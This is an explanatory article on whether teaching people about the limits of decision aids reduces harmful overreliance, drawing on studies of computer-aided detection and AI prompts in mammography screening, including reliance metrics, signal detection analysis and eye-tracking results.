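# Does teaching operators about AI limitations reduce harmful overreliance?

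## What is harmful overreliance, and how is it measured?

Overreliance on automation means accepting a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, when the machine is wrong. It can arise wherever software does part of a job and a person makes the final decision, such as when a radiologist reads a scan on which a program has marked suspicious spots, or a plant operator gets a computer's diagnosis of a fault. The person is there partly to catch the software's mistakes and often does, but sometimes lets through a mistake they would have caught without the software. Researchers first described such lapses in aviation and later in medicine. An obvious remedy is to teach people where the software fails.

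Breast screening illustrates the difficulty. A reader, usually a radiologist, looks at a set of breast X-rays (a mammogram) and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Since 1998 readers have had computer-aided detection (CAD), software that places marks, called prompts, on areas worth a second look. The reader still decides what each marked area is. Sensitivity is the percentage of cases with disease that a person or machine correctly flags, and specificity is the percentage of cases without disease that they correctly clear. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, found that readers with CAD caught 52% of the cancers in a test set, while a separate group without it caught 68%, even though extra marks on an image should not reduce sensitivity.

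An imperfect aid can cause two kinds of error. A reader makes an omission error when CAD leaves a tumour unmarked and the reader, seeing no prompt, clears the woman. Recalling a woman because CAD marked harmless tissue is a commission error. Both stem from automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search and checking.

But people can also go wrong by ignoring an aid that is right, so there are four outcomes to keep apart.

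| | The reader goes along with the aid | The reader overrides the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **The aid is right** (it marks a cancer, or leaves a healthy breast unmarked) | Correct reliance: the reader recalls the woman with cancer and clears the healthy one | Underreliance: the reader dismisses a mark on a real cancer, or recalls a healthy woman whose images CAD left unmarked |
| **The aid is wrong** (it misses a cancer, or marks harmless tissue) | Overreliance: the reader clears the woman with cancer (omission) or recalls the healthy one (commission) | Correct self-reliance: the reader finds the unmarked cancer, or dismisses the false mark |

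*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, also defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Neither definition includes harm. If someone reading a scan would have missed the tumour anyway, the software failed to help but made nothing worse. Overreliance is harmful when the person would have been right alone. Much of the difficulty in measuring it arises because nobody can observe the same person making the same decision afresh both with and without the aid.

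### Behaviour, not opinion

People can overrely on a machine even when they underestimate its accuracy, so asking how much they trust it does not settle whether they overrely on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as something people do, which can differ from how they feel about the machine. In an experiment that the psychologist Linda Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students worked through simulated flights, tracking a target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated monitor that announced events. Skitka told them that the monitor could fail and that the gauges never would. The monitor announced 94 of 100 events, but these students guessed about 81%. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students with no monitor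 missed 0.18 of the same six.

How often people agree with the aid is the easiest figure to collect, but it includes cases where they did not rely on the aid, such as when a reader had already spotted the tumour. In most experiments on AI advice, participants therefore give an answer, see the advice, and answer again. Researchers then look only at cases where the first answer and the advice differed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios for these cases. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the aid was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the aid was wrong. Someone who always judged the advice correctly would score 100% on both.

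*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that people fell far short of ideal reliance on AI, more often by relying on it too little than too much. It pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. People who initially disagreed with a correct AI switched to its answer 34% of the time, while those who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 80% of the time. The two-step procedure, in which people answer before and after seeing the AI's output, may account for some of this underreliance, since someone who has just committed to an answer has a reason to stick to it. Researchers can also learn little from this procedure about aids whose output is visible from the start, because there is no first answer to compare.

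These measures are even harder to apply to chatbots. A user may adopt a chatbot's argument while rejecting its recommendation, or absorb its framing over twenty turns without ever explicitly deciding to accept it. For such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final draft, whether users check sources, or whether they reach their goal.

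### The joint result

A hospital has little reason to care about reliance for its own sake. What it wants to know is how many cancers the reader and the aid find together, which is their joint performance. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, borrowed a method from reliability engineering and split the reader's misses according to whether the aid had succeeded or failed. Turned round to count cancers found, with q for the aid's own sensitivity, their equation reads:

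joint sensitivity = q × (reader's sensitivity when the aid marks the cancer) + (1 − q) × (reader's sensitivity when it does not)

In a hypothetical example, readers working alone find 70% of cancers. With an aid, they find 80% of the cancers it marks and 45% of those it leaves unmarked. If the aid marks 90% of cancers, readers find 76.5% overall (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 45), which is better than working alone. If it marks only 70%, they find 69.5%, which is slightly worse. They break even when the aid marks about 71% of cancers (q ≈ 0.71).

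Suppose a training course makes readers more wary. They now find 55% of the unmarked cancers instead of 45%. But they also dismiss a few more correct prompts, so they find 77% of the marked cancers instead of 80%.

| | Aid marks 90% of cancers | Aid marks 70% of cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 70% | 70% |
| With the aid, before training | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| With the aid, after training | 74.8% | 70.4% |

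The course reduced overreliance on missed cancers by the same amount in both columns. With the weaker aid, the pair found more cancers after the course. With the better aid, they found fewer, because the three-point loss applies to nine in ten cancers and the ten-point gain to only one in ten. For this course, the net effect is harmful when q is above about 0.77. An evaluation that reported only the rise from 45% to 55% would make the course look successful with either aid.

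Skitka's students are a real example of the same arithmetic. Those with the monitor did far worse on the six unannounced events but responded correctly to 88.67 out of 100 events overall, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

The 45% alone does not prove that the aid did harm, because the cancers that software misses tend to be hard for people too. Suppose the aid marks 90% of cancers, and readers working alone would have found 72% of those and 52% of the rest, or 70% overall. The aid then lowered their detection of the cancers it missed by seven points, from 52% to 45%. But if they would have found 73% and 43%, the overall rate is still 70%, and the aid did not reduce their detection of the cancers it missed. Telling these cases apart requires comparing detection of the same cancers with and without the aid.

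Strigini and colleagues warn that a better aid may make readers less attentive, so the reader's two percentages could fall as q rises. They also point out that if the reader's habits stay fixed, even a perfect aid can only raise the pair's success rate to the reader's rate on marked cases, which is 80% in the example. The formula counts only women with cancer. Readers could reach 100% by recalling everyone, so specificity needs a matching calculation.

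### Suspicion and discrimination

The wary readers in the example doubted the aid more both when it was wrong and when it was right. Training might instead have taught them to tell good advice from bad. The difference between these two effects matters more than any other in judging whether teaching works.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with people picking out faint signals from noise, gives each a number. For advice, it starts from two rates: how often a person follows good advice and how often the same person follows bad advice. Let z turn a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Discrimination, written d′, is z(rate for good advice) minus z(rate for bad advice). It is zero for someone who follows both equally often. The criterion, c, is minus half the sum of the two z values, and it describes a general leaning: in the convention of Berger and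 colleagues, a positive c means reluctance to take advice of any quality. (The literature can confuse a newcomer here. Many papers call d′ "sensitivity", which is not the medical sense of the word, and in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking an AI system's recommendations, it is a negative c that means readiness to reject.)

Berger and colleagues also give a formula for joint accuracy, which assumes that the person and the aid err independently and that the person never changes an answer that matches the aid's. The pair gets a case right if both were right, if only the person was right and rejected the bad advice, or if only the aid was right and the person took its advice. If the person is right 70% of the time and the aid 80%, both are right in 56% of cases, only the person in 14%, and only the aid in 24%.

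Suppose that when the aid contradicts a person, they follow good advice 60% of the time and bad advice 40% of the time. Joint accuracy is then about 79%, slightly below that of the aid alone. If the person became more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad (d′ still about 0.5), the rates might fall to 40% and 23%, and joint accuracy to about 76%. If d′ instead doubled to about 1 and the person's overall tendency to follow advice stayed the same, the rates would be 69% and 31%, and joint accuracy about 82%. The suspicious person has the lowest joint accuracy of the three but follows bad advice least often, so a study that measured only overreliance would rank them first.

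Reluctance to follow advice helps when the person is more accurate than the aid, as Berger and colleagues' model also shows. In their data, however, the AI was usually more accurate. The pooled rates quoted earlier (34% for good advice, 20% for bad) give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and too reluctant to follow the AI. Telling them to be more careful with it would not have corrected either problem.

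Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the fourfold table because it scores decisions by their outcomes. A reader who is right 70% of the time is sensible to defer to an aid that is right 95% of the time, yet the table records overreliance whenever the aid is wrong. Guo and colleagues instead compare how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree with how often an ideal decision-maker would do so given the same information. They then imagine a second ideal decision-maker who must side with the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but who picks the best occasions. The gap in performance between the two ideal decision-makers is the loss from relying too much or too little, and the gap between the second one and the real person is the loss from failing to distinguish when to side with the AI. The objection is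 fair, but most experiments still report their results in the table's terms, mainly because it is easy to fill in.

### Three things called training

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Whether that is true depends a good deal on the kind of training, and "training" can mean at least three activities.

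A warning teaches users by telling them that the aid can fail, and perhaps how. Skitka's students received one, as did CAD users, whose device label carried an instruction not to drop a suspicious finding merely because the software had not marked it. A warning only that the aid can fail gives people no way to tell which cases it gets wrong, so unless it also makes them look harder, it can at most make them more suspicious of the aid in every case. A warning that describes where the aid fails could in principle do more.

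Failure exposure is training in which people experience real or staged failures of the aid and get feedback. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared it with a warning. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an automated alarm and fault-diagnosis system. During training, some experienced the system missing faults, while others were only told that failures might occur. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, compare such practice to flight simulators, where trainee pilots experience far more breakdowns than they ever will in the air. They also raise the more controversial option of planting fictitious cases with wrong prompts in readers' ordinary workload, rarely, but often enough to keep the memory of failures fresh.

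Training can drill readers in a checking procedure without changing their beliefs about the aid. For example, readers learn to examine the films unaided, mark everything suspicious, and only then look at the prompts. They must never clear a patient they would have recalled just because a prompt is missing. If they follow this rule, a missing prompt cannot lead them to dismiss a tumour they have seen. Alberdi and colleagues doubt that readers can follow it, since much of an expert's judgement is involuntary. They add that the rule is not strictly rational either, because the lack of a prompt from a good aid is evidence against cancer. Suppose that a reader gives a faint shadow a 10% chance of being cancer, and that the aid marks 90% of cancers and 20% of harmless shadows like this one. If no prompt appears, the chance falls to about 1.4%. The rule protects against wrongly dismissing a cancer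 the aid has missed, but it requires readers to ignore this evidence.

Actual courses combine these elements. In the introductory session of a British trial of CAD for the Health Technology Assessment programme, readers were told how often prompts appear, shown examples of cases where CAD often prompts wrongly, and instructed to read the films in the normal way first. If the session had changed their behaviour, it would have been impossible to tell which part caused the change.

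### What each kind of study can establish

That same trial is a good example of a design in which each reader works both with and without the aid. Fifty readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with prompts and once without, at least a week apart and in random order. Because the same readers judged the same cases both ways, differences in reader skill and case difficulty don't bias the comparison. The trial found no significant average effect of CAD on sensitivity or specificity. But Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed the data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* and warn that common methods of assessment may miss the ways in which aids make decisions worse. The handbook chapter describes helpful and harmful effects, on different readers and different cancers, that cancelled out in the average. The trial also contained only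 about 16 cancers that CAD had missed, too few to say much about how readers behave when it fails.

To find that out, researchers have to plant errors. Skitka had the monitor fail to report six events whose timing was known. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, to establish the system's credibility, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. No real AI produced any of the suggestions. Planting errors gives researchers plenty of failures to count, but they also need an unaided comparison to tell a misleading aid from a hard case. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a design with both, in which 120 medical students prescribed with correct alerts, with incorrect alerts and with none. In the simplest scenarios, correct alerts cut omission errors by 38.3% and incorrect ones raised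 them by 33.3%. Such figures give the terms inside the joint formula but not q, because the experimenter chose how often the aid would fail, and a product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40 might not stay in use for long.

Field studies measure the total effect of an aid in ordinary work. The largest one discussed in the handbook chapter, by Fenton and colleagues in 2007, covered 43 screening centres and more than 200,000 patients over four years. Readers using CAD recalled more women and ordered more biopsies, with a negligible gain in cancers found. Field studies are more realistic than any laboratory experiment, but clinics that buy an aid may differ from those that do not, and they rarely show which wrong decisions the aid caused.

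Miss rates measured in a laboratory trial don't carry over directly to the clinic, because the mix of cases can differ. In an example from Strigini and colleagues, readers using the aid miss 14.3% of easy cancers and 60.5% of difficult ones. The same readers with the same aid would miss 23.5% of all cancers in a trial where a fifth are difficult, but 18.9% in a clinic where a tenth are. Readers may also behave differently in the clinic because cancer is much rarer there. Fewer than one in a hundred screened women has cancer, whereas a third of the women in the British trial did. If the aid marks nine cancers in ten, a reader in routine screening sees a cancer it missed in fewer than one in a thousand cases and may not recognise the miss, so in daily work readers will mostly find the aid reliable.

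## Why did some mammogram readers miss more cancers with computer aids?

The British trial in which 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without CAD began partly as a question about staffing. In Britain two people usually read each mammogram. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, wanted to know what CAD was worth to the national screening programme, and the trial was also meant to show whether a radiographer with CAD could stand in for a radiologist as the second reader. (A related idea, one reader with CAD in place of two readers, was the subject of *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008).)

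Thirty of the readers were radiologists, 15 were radiographers and five were breast clinicians. They used the R2 ImageChecker, then the market-leading software. Earlier evaluations had put its sensitivity at around 90%, but it produced many prompts, about two per case. Of the 60 cancers, screening had caught 40. The other 20 were interval cancers, which came to light before the next screening round. A panel of radiologists reviewed the earlier films and judged that screening had missed them.

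CAD made no measurable difference. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 76% to 80% both with and without it, and specificity hardly changed. Taylor and colleagues then assembled a second set of films designed to favour CAD. It contained 44 cancers, all of which readers had previously missed, and the team favoured those that CAD had marked. Thirty-five readers found 81% of the cancers with CAD and 78% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

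### Changes that cancelled out

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, reexamined the records of the first set and found that readers had not ignored the prompts, even though the average effect was zero. They counted how often a reader judged a cancer correctly in one condition and incorrectly in the other.

| | Right only with CAD | Right only without CAD |
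|---|---|---|
| **CAD had marked the cancer** | 147 | 113 |
| **CAD had missed the cancer** | 73 | 89 |

Out of almost 3,000 decisions, 220 were better with CAD and 202 were worse, so the average barely changed. Experts often change their minds when they see the same films again, and many of these reversals would have happened without CAD. But random changes should split the same way in both rows, and these did not (p = 0.03). The evidence of harm is weaker, because a split of 89 to 73, taken alone, could easily be luck.

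Readers also left most of CAD's potential benefit unused. Working alone, they missed cancers 741 times, and in 314 of those cases CAD had marked the tumour. If they had recalled every correctly marked cancer and kept their own correct decisions, their sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points instead of about half a point.

The readers' error rate changed significantly only for healthy women whose films had no marks. With CAD, the share of these women wrongly recalled was 6 percentage points lower, apparently because the lack of marks reassured readers. The same reassurance would be dangerous for a woman whose cancer the software had missed, but the trial included too few such cancers to measure the danger.

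### A test set full of missed cancers

The 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which produced the 52% and 68% figures, grew out of an attempt to measure that danger. They chose 60 cases, including 30 cancers, so that CAD had missed 20 of the cancers. It had marked only the wrong places on 11 of these and placed no marks on the other nine. The software therefore missed two in three cancers in this experiment, compared with roughly three in ten in the trial's own sets.

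The team hid the change as well as they could. All 20 readers had taken part in the trial, and the number of cases, the number of correctly marked cancers and the reading procedure stayed close to what they were used to.

The study originally had no unaided group because it aimed only to find out how often readers fail when the software fails. But 52% was so low that the team needed to know whether the cancers were simply hard to detect, so they recruited 19 other readers to judge the same films without CAD.

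| Correct decisions | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |
| 10 cancers that CAD marked | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 18 healthy women with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap is widest for the nine cancers with no marks. One of the women with these cancers was recalled by 16 of the 20 readers with CAD, but for each of seven others, at least 18 of the 20 decided against recall.

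Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see. Six senior readers from the unaided group looked at the 30 cancers again, knowing where each tumour was. From their answers, the team classed six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. Without those six, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. For the remaining cancers that CAD had not marked, it was 33% and 54%. The difficulty of the films therefore explains part of the low sensitivity, but not the gap between the groups.

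A more serious weakness is that the team could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because it thought of the unaided group only afterwards. The group with CAD contained more radiologists (12 of 20, against 6 of 19), so it was probably not less qualified, but its members may have been more reluctant to recall patients. They also did worse on the ten cancers that CAD had marked correctly. That difference was not statistically significant, but missing prompts cannot explain it. If nine points of every gap came from the readers rather than the software, the effect on wrongly marked cancers would shrink from 13 points to only four. The effect on unmarked cancers would shrink from 25 points to 16, or from 21 to 12 if the invisible cancers are excluded.

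Studies in which the same people read with and without CAD avoid this problem, and Alberdi and colleagues describe several in their handbook chapter. In one, they examined 5,839 reports from the British trial to see which spots each reader had marked as suspicious. Readers using CAD were less likely to notice a tumour it had not marked, or to judge it malignant, than when they read without CAD. Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, and found the same for visible masses that CAD had left unmarked. When Zheng and colleagues made the prompts less accurate, their seven radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas. Together with the 2004 experiment, these results make a fairly strong case that missing prompts lead readers to miss cancers, though the size of the effect is much less certain.

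### What the readers had learned about CAD

The readers who used CAD in the 2004 experiment had some teaching about the software's limits. They had all worked through a training set and attended the British trial's introductory session, which covered how often prompts appeared, typical wrong prompts and the rule of reading the films first. They got the same instructions again for the 2004 experiment.

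This teaching covered false prompts, but the harm came from missing prompts. Alberdi and colleagues' account of the session doesn't mention which cancers CAD misses or how often. Before the new experiment, the team deliberately did not tell readers that the software's sensitivity had dropped, because a warning would have changed the behaviour they wanted to observe. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, the trial's readers knew the study was about CAD but had no detailed information about the implications of their choices.

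A course would understandably dwell on false prompts, since those are what users notice. According to Radiology Today, CAD makes about 2,000 false marks in a thousand cases and one mark that finds a cancer, which makes it hard for radiologists to trust the software at all. Alberdi and colleagues report that researchers who watched British readers at work found that the readers wanted to know what each prompt meant. A reader might decide, for instance, that CAD had reacted to overlapping shadows, but when a prompt is missing, the reader has nothing to interpret.

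Teaching readers about false prompts might even make them rely more on the absence of prompts. If they think most marks are meaningless, they may see an unmarked film as more likely to be normal. This is conjecture, because the trial had no group of readers who skipped the session. Readers might also have done worse without it, so the trial cannot show that the session failed.

The instruction to read the films first was more relevant to missed cancers, but a reader who follows it may still search less thoroughly because they know prompts are coming. Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast CAD succeeds where human readers may falter* raises this possibility about a study in which readers made one diagnosis from the films alone and another after seeing the computer's marks. They may have paid less attention to calcifications (specks of calcium that can indicate cancer) because they knew the computer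 would find them.

Readers may also become more willing to clear borderline cases because they expect CAD to mark anything that matters. Alberdi and colleagues point out in the handbook chapter that such readers never reverse a decision because a prompt is missing, so they follow the rule against doing that and still miss the cancer. The device label's warning against dropping a finding that CAD has not marked has a similar limitation, because it can help only readers who realise that missing prompts influence them.

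Several readers did not notice that the software had become much worse, with correct prompts for fewer of the cancers. Only ten of the 20 filled in the questionnaire after the experiment. Four of the ten thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Eight thought the new cases were as easy as the old ones, or easier, and five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. Readers could hardly have noticed the misses unless someone had told them which women had cancer.

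### Was it a mistake to trust a missing prompt?

Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that taking a missing prompt as a sign of no cancer could be rational when an aid seldom misses one, and these readers knew from the trial that CAD was very sensitive. Somewhere between one in twelve and one in four of the unmarked cases in the trial's sets were cancers, compared with nine of 27 in the new set. On this view, the readers were applying a sensible rule but had not been told that the proportion of cancers among unmarked cases was now higher.

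The figures for unmarked cases partly support this. Readers with CAD recalled 21% of women with cancer and 6% of women without cancer, compared with 46% and 12% for readers without CAD. In signal detection terms, d′, which measures how well readers told cancers from healthy cases, was about 0.75 with CAD and 1.07 without. The criterion, which measures reluctance to recall, differed more, at about 1.2 with CAD and 0.6 without. So readers with CAD discriminated somewhat less well, but the larger change was that they were generally more reluctant to recall women whose films had no marks.

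Whether that reluctance does more harm than good depends on how rare cancer is and how good the software is. Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 80 have cancer. The software puts no marks on the mammograms of eight women with cancer and 3,000 healthy women. If missing prompts changed readers' decisions as much as the experiment suggests, readers would miss two more cancers and recall 180 fewer healthy women. Some screening programmes might accept that trade-off. But if the software left 24 of the 80 cancers unmarked, the same proportion as in the experiment, readers would miss six more cancers for the same reduction in recalls. Readers need to know roughly how often the software misses cancers to rely sensibly on a missing prompt, and the session seems to have left that out.

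Half the women in the test set had cancer, which is another common objection to the study. This cannot easily explain why one group did worse, because both groups saw the same films. But Alberdi and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which mammographers' accuracy on a test correlated only weakly with their accuracy in the clinic.

### The best readers and the hardest cancers

If CAD helped with some cancers and hindered with others, it may also have helped some readers and hindered others. To look for such a pattern in the British trial, Povyakalo and colleagues used the readings made without CAD to score each cancer's difficulty and each reader's discriminating ability. Difficulty is the share of readers who missed the cancer. It averaged 0.24 across the 60 cancers and was zero for the 18 that everyone found. Discriminating ability is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A reader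 who recalls 80% of the women with cancer and clears 80% of the healthy ones scores 0.6, while one who recalls women at random scores zero. The readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

The team then fitted a regression model to the decisions made without CAD and another to the decisions made with it. Each gives the probability that a reader of a certain ability recalls a cancer of a certain difficulty. The estimated impact of CAD is the difference between them:

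impact = P(recall with CAD) − P(recall without CAD)

The models estimate that a reader of ability 0.51 has a 75.0% chance of detecting a cancer of difficulty 0.28 with CAD and a 66.3% chance without it, a gain of 8.7 percentage points. For a reader of ability 0.76 and a cancer that half the readers missed, the estimated chance is 51.0% with CAD and 73.5% without it, a drop of 22.5 points.

Povyakalo and colleagues plotted these estimates to choose dividing lines, at 0.65 for ability and 0.5 for difficulty, and then compared the readers' actual decisions with and without CAD. With CAD, the 44 readers below the ability line recalled slightly more of the 45 easier cancers, a gain of 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028). The six most discriminating readers recalled fewer of the 15 harder cancers, a loss of 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257). The loss per decision was nine times the gain but applied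 to far fewer decisions, with about 13 recalls lost out of 90 and 32 gained out of 1,980.

Which cancers CAD marked may explain why it affected readers differently. It marked 82% of the easier cancers, so it could remind weaker readers of ones they had overlooked. It marked only 27% of the harder ones. Weaker readers would have missed most of those anyway, but the strongest readers found more of them unaided and may have dismissed some when no prompt appeared. If so, a course on CAD's limits aimed at novices would not reach the readers who most need to hear about missed cancers.

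Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and the result for the six readers is fragile. The team chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were, which tends to exaggerate them. The six readers were also selected for doing well without CAD, and some of that was probably luck, so they might have done worse on a second reading even without prompts.

Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because ability did not correlate significantly with sensitivity. But a p-value of 0.08 is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Without CAD, the six readers found 40% of the harder cancers and the other 44 found 29%. If that lead was all luck, losing it would account for 11 of the 14.5 points. It probably wasn't all luck, but CAD may not have caused the whole loss.

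It is also unclear whether missing prompts caused the loss. When the team looked separately at cancers that CAD had marked correctly and those it had not, they found no significant effect in either group. The largest estimated loss in their model, 43 points, was for the most discriminating reader on cancers that CAD had marked correctly.

### CAD in American clinics

American clinics were buying CAD while British researchers were still testing it. Fenton and colleagues conducted a field study of 43 centres, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. Afterwards, specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so the rise could be due to chance. The centres found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before introducing CAD and 4.20 after. The team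 estimated that each additional cancer found with CAD came with 157 additional recalls and 15 additional biopsies.

In 2011 Fenton and colleagues followed this with a study of 1.6 million mammograms. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) reported that CAD was again associated with lower specificity and no better sensitivity for invasive cancers. The changes were smaller this time. NEJM Clinician reports that at centres that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

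So the clearest harm in these clinics was unnecessary recalls, whereas the readers in the 2004 experiment recalled too few women. These findings are compatible. If CAD marks nine cancers in ten, and readers' sensitivity rises by five percentage points on those but falls by 25 on the rest, their overall sensitivity still rises by two points.

Robert Nishikawa, a researcher in radiology and medical physics at the University of Chicago, thought most studies of CAD were invalid. AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011) reports his view that well-run studies show modest increases in both sensitivity and recalls, and that CAD helps by finding cancers earlier rather than finding more of them. When CAD helps find a cancer a year early, that cancer is no longer there to find the next year, so the yearly total may hardly change.

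The possible gain is also small. In an abstract for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, Nishikawa, who disclosed a financial interest as a shareholder, calculated that halving readers' misses would raise the detection rate by only 10%. Ordinary year-to-year variation could hide an increase of that size.

This is a good reason not to treat a flat detection rate as proof that CAD is useless. It also applies in part to the sensitivity figures, because Fenton and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if a diagnosis followed within a year. It does not explain the fall in specificity, and it does not apply to experiments in which people read the same films with and without CAD.

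Later American records, from 2003 to 2009, cover 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists interpreted with CAD and 129,807 that they interpreted without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was almost the same. Some of the radiologists had worked both ways, so their results can be compared without differences in skill between users and non-users affecting the comparison. Among them, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). For a radiologist who finds 90% of cancers unaided, that would mean finding about 83% with CAD.

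This is the closest clinical data come to the British finding of missed cancers. But the confidence interval is wide, and mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without CAD. A radiologist might use CAD at one clinic but not at another with different patients. The comparison also does not show whether the extra misses were cancers that CAD had left unmarked.

Taylor and colleagues had suggested that readers might make better use of prompts if they had longer to get used to them. The 2007 field study gives little support to this idea. Centres had used CAD for up to 25 months, but Fenton and colleagues found no significant change in its effect over time. The results were also much the same when they left out the first three months at each centre.

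## How much do wrong AI suggestions mislead clinicians now?

The CAD studies tested software from around 2000. Newer AI programs do much the same job, and experienced readers still miss cancers that the software misses. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme as they judged 60 mammograms, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with a commercial program from Lunit. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The program marks suspicious areas and scores each one from 0 to 100.

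The team picked the cases so that the program was wrong on almost half of them. It had missed 14 cancers and had marked healthy tissue in 14 women without cancer. In the other 32 cases, it had correctly marked 26 cancers and left six healthy women unmarked. For the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% (about ten cancers) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

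That 32-point loss is larger than any in the 2004 CAD experiment. Differences between groups of readers cannot explain it, because the same ten people read the same images both times. But everyone read without AI first, so anything else that changed between the two rounds would look like an effect of AI. A long habit of relying on AI is an unlikely cause, because these readers had little previous experience of working with it, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

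### Where the readers looked

The eye tracker recorded fixations, moments when a reader's gaze rests on one spot. On cancers that the program had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less when the program had not highlighted the right area, and so missed the tumour. The readers' gaze did not change on cases where the program was right, so AI had not made them hastier on every case.

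The change in gaze is small, though, at about 6%, or less than one fixation in a 25-second reading, while median sensitivity fell by almost half. Readers may also have looked at a tumour and dismissed it because it had no mark, and the fixation rate cannot distinguish this from a failure to look. The two errors call for different training. Drilling readers to search the whole image first might help those who never look at the tumour, but those who see it and dismiss it need to know how often the program misses cancers.

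### Why false alarms did less harm

By contrast, readers made fewer unnecessary recalls when false marks were on the screen. For the 14 healthy women whose images the program had wrongly marked, median specificity was 39% with AI and 21% without it. Readers' fixations were slightly shorter (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), which Taib and colleagues interpret as a quicker, more superficial look at the false marks. As with CAD, readers can inspect and reject a false mark but not a missing one.

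This could explain why false marks did no harm, but not why readers did better with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, a normal mammogram with three marks scoring 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read alone, and two did with AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Unaided specificity was also only 21%, so most readers found these images suspicious without any marks, and false marks could change few correct decisions to wrong ones.

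Or the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone. With AI, the median share of women they recalled fell from 71% to 39% among those with missed cancers and from 79% to 61% among the healthy women with false marks. Readers with CAD in the 2004 experiment also recalled fewer women, both with and without cancer, when the films had no marks. General reluctance would look like harm among women with cancer and like an improvement among healthy women. The larger fall among women with cancer suggests that reluctance is not the whole explanation, but 14 cases of each kind are too few to be sure.

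Taib and colleagues advise vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks anyway. They advise against doing this by showing more marks, because readers spent a median of 34 seconds on images with four or more marks and 25 seconds on images with none. Lowering the score at which a mark appears would catch more cancers but also add marks, so vendors would need a more accurate program to follow both pieces of advice.

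### Wrong suggestions that readers followed

The main earlier benchmark is Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 experiment with planted suggestions, and here readers did follow wrong ones. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard scale on which radiologists grade breast findings and which guides the next step in a patient's care. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the share of mammograms that readers put in the correct category:

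| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average. Thomas Dratsch said it was surprising that wrong suggestions affected even these radiologists.

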